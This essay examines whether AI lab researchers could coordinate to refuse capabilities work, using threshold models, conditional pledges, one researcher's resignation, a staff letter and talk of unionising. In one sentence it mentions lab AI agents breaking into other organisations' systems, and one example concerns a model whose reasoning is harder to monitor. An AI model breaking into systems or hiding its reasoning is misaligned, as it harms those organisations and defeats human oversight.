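Automation could weaken the effect of stigma even if nobody's opinion changed. If 95% of 1,000 qualified people refuse to work for a lab, it cannot fill 1,000 research posts, but it can still fill 50 posts supervising AI agents. Scott Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published on Astral Codex Ten, warns that self-improving AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as next year, so they may never again have as much leverage as they do now. If he is right, a norm against joining labs that takes a generation to form will come too late.

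### One hundred people and a riot

Even where the pool is small enough, someone has to refuse before the others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) how much can depend on the first person to act. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

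If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because everyone else would be waiting to see at least two rioters. Granovetter noted that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered crowd as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

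The same thing can happen with refusal. An engineer's threshold is the number of colleagues who must refuse capabilities work before that engineer does. It will be high if refusing alone would hurt the engineer or seems pointless, so each of the arguments for joining raises it. If hearing "someone else will build it" added just one to every threshold in the original crowd, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so nobody would refuse.

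The model also implies that few refusals could mean either that nearly everyone is content with the work or that many would leave if a handful of others went first. Lab staff know even less than Granovetter's crowd, since they can see their own team but not what people at other labs are thinking. Researchers could ask lab employees how many colleagues would have to leave before they would leave too, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

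### Promising to refuse together

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once enough others have made it, so nobody has to go first. Only one person acted in Granovetter's altered crowd of 100. Suppose instead that everyone in it signs a paper giving their threshold and promising to act if at least that many others will. Each signer has 99 fellow signers, which is enough to meet every threshold, so the pledge binds everyone.

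It doesn't help when the thresholds are too high overall. In the crowd where every threshold has risen by one, the most reluctant person needs 100 others, and there are only 99. That person drops out, which leaves the next most reluctant person one short, and so on until nobody is left.

Researchers at a lab would probably cluster around the same threshold for refusing more than people in either crowd. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 10 would refuse in any case, 490 would refuse if at least 300 others did, and 500 never would. A pledge would raise the number who refuse from 10 to 500. But if the 490 needed 600 others, it would change nothing.

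In a 2025 online discussion, an Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities said that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be much better than the current course. The employee would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but didn't believe that they did. This person has a high threshold for quitting and a low estimate of others' willingness to quit, and a successful pledge could correct that estimate.

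A pledge to resign is hard to enforce. A court is very unlikely to make someone resign because they signed a statement. The temptation to break the promise is also greatest when the pledge succeeds, since a lab that had just lost half its researchers would pay the rest a great deal to stay. The Free State Project, whose members pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed, reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. Signers could put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the promise, but it would have to be very large to matter to people on lab salaries. They could also promise something smaller than resigning, such as refusing to work on one project.

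A secret pledge carries a different risk, because an employer who saw the list early could dismiss or sideline the people on it. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October have warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes their account, but staff who fear the same treatment will hesitate to sign.

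An organiser could publish the running total and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Signers would have to trust the organiser to verify every signature and to hide the list from companies that are good at tracing leaks. Secrecy would also remove the embarrassment that might make people keep their word.

### Jacob Coxon goes first

Jacob Coxon refused without waiting for others to do the same. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and from May at Anthropic, working to make AI more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

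Going first cost him money. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares vested and quotes him as saying that he had nothing more to gain from the company's valuation. In November he also pledged to donate his equity, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, thezvi. Since none of his Anthropic shares had vested, this was presumably his OpenAI equity.

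Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to build superintelligence themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish version of the thread, includes his objection that nobody should launch this endgame from a private company's Slack. He thought that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path.

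He was optimistic about coordination and did not claim that the race was unstoppable. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American labs more feasible. Preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he ended by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment "to call for different conditions".

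That question directly challenges the inevitability claim. Coxon left his job, but his former colleagues could call for different conditions and keep theirs. He seems to have been unsure what leaving would achieve beyond publicity. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could build such AI responsibly without government action or an industry-wide slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

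His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Other researchers had left with similar warnings, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 (NDTV). This time, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly confirmed much of what he said while still working at Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) identifies as new in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

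Their support made the warning far more credible, but it may have done little for stigma. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and Coxon had praised the sincerity of the colleagues he left. Nobody involved suggested that engineers should be ashamed to work at Anthropic, so the public heard a lot of alarm about the technology but hardly any disapproval of the people building it.

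The thresholds for speaking out and for leaving seem to be very different. More researchers described their fears in public that month, and within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. Boston 25 News notes in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that this consensus came after Coxon's resignation. Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit, because the labs had already alarmed people that summer when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Antonin, who admires him, thinks the uproar reflected what the world already suspected.

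Coxon's departure does not seem to have slowed Anthropic, which released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. Somebody else could take over his pretraining work, so the replaceability argument may be roughly right about his job. But it leaves out most of the effect of his refusal, because his replacement could not also have resigned in public.

### A letter that asked nothing of its signers

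Six weeks earlier, lab employees had taken a collective step that involved much less personal sacrifice. In the July statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the day the statement appeared, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

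The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point, and they promised nothing themselves, so an engineer could sign and keep making models more capable without any inconsistency. Leike, who had quit OpenAI over safety, signed as an employee of Anthropic.

In the terms of Granovetter's model, the letter gave staff some information about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it helped to "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it, which people need if each is waiting for others to move. But signing with the employer's approval shows only that someone is worried, not whether they would give anything up.

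Some signatories also repeated the premise that makes refusal look naive. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to slow it down, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That was nearly true of companies, but an engineer who takes it to be true of individual people has a reason not to be the first to refuse.

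### Should safety researchers call for a ban?

The 2025 discussion in which the Anthropic employee said they might quit began with a proposal to stigmatise silence rather than lab work. Two writers argued that people who join labs to reduce the risk, but would prefer a ban on superintelligence, should say so publicly. They argued that others should praise employees who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who keep quiet.

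According to one argument, politicians notice when insiders talk about risk but never say they want everyone, including themselves, to stop. Politicians can easily conclude that the insiders don't mean it or only want more money for their own projects. On this view, a lab researcher who supports a ban only in private makes it harder for anyone else to propose one.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban had no realistic chance and that governments would implement it badly. He expected that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or reach his managers and reduce his influence over how the company built its models. He thought an internal memo would do more good. He also doubted that as many as 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly call for a ban. A supporter of the proposal replied that 12 respected people inside one lab would be enough to change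 what their colleagues felt able to say.

The disagreement is partly about thresholds, and nobody has the data to settle it. The supporter's estimate looks a little better after September 2026, when several other admissions followed Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon. But the admissions were about danger, and far fewer insiders called for a ban.

Another objection was that asking all safety-minded staff to support a pause would require some of them to lie. One OpenAI employee, for example, opposed any pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Another participant warned that such a norm would pressure people to say things more extreme than they believed. The proposers answered that they wanted staff to state only views they already held.

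A supporter of the proposal also thought politicians would have to take notice if every alignment researcher resigned. The DeepMind researcher replied that labs employ many other people who train models to follow instructions, and could easily present them to politicians as the alignment team. If so, even the reassuring appearance that safety staff give a lab may be replaceable.

The argument came up again in November 2026, in a dispute over whether worried employees should quit. Scott Alexander gave the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to the view that they should, whatever their role and however their company compares with its rivals. He supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks humanity's chances will depend on labs having worried people in them, and that a campaign to get those people to quit would ruin this fallback plan.

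Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks it is obvious that people who leave while raising the alarm have an effect, and that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Alexander is applying the less careful claim to all worried staff. That claim is much more plausible for people who do safety work than for people like Coxon, whose resignation did not reduce Anthropic's safety research. Coxon's example therefore supports Zvi's case well, but it can't show that safety researchers should also resign.

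### Organising by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no frontier-lab researchers are publicly known to have made a conditional pledge to refuse work, gone on strike, or left in a wave. The best-known group departure over safety is still the seven people who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded another lab.

The one strike vote at the labs' offices was over unfair labour practices, not AI risk. On 2 September, about 14,000 security guards authorised the strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but work for outside agencies.

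Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October over its military work. She had helped organise a demonstration, and after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her: "We should have gone on strike this year." She also thinks that attention to rogue AI lets managers avoid responsibility for choices they are making now. People who refuse for her reasons might struggle to sign the same pledge as people who refuse for Coxon's.

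In late November, Axios reported on disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), some staff thought all new training should stop, others thought people would always be able to control AI, and both companies went on training. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence over company strategy and suggests that any deal between the labs would need their support.

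Alexander wants staff to use that influence to organise as workers. He thinks they would need less legal protection than most workers, because a company that can't replace its top researchers will want to negotiate if a dozen of them threaten to leave. An American employer generally can't fire people for acting together over working conditions, even without a formal union. Staff who strike over safety alone lose that protection, though he expects companies would still be reluctant to fire them.

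Alexander's main example is very close to a conditional pledge. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's organised staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. If they would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would go first. Alexander thinks a deal between workers would attract less antitrust scrutiny than one between the companies, although he admits that this example may be on the edge of what is legal.

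He also concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. The plan depends on the strikers being hard to replace, since an employer can legally hire permanent replacements. Replacement is probably a small risk this year for top researchers, but it may already be a large one for engineers who write well-specified code.
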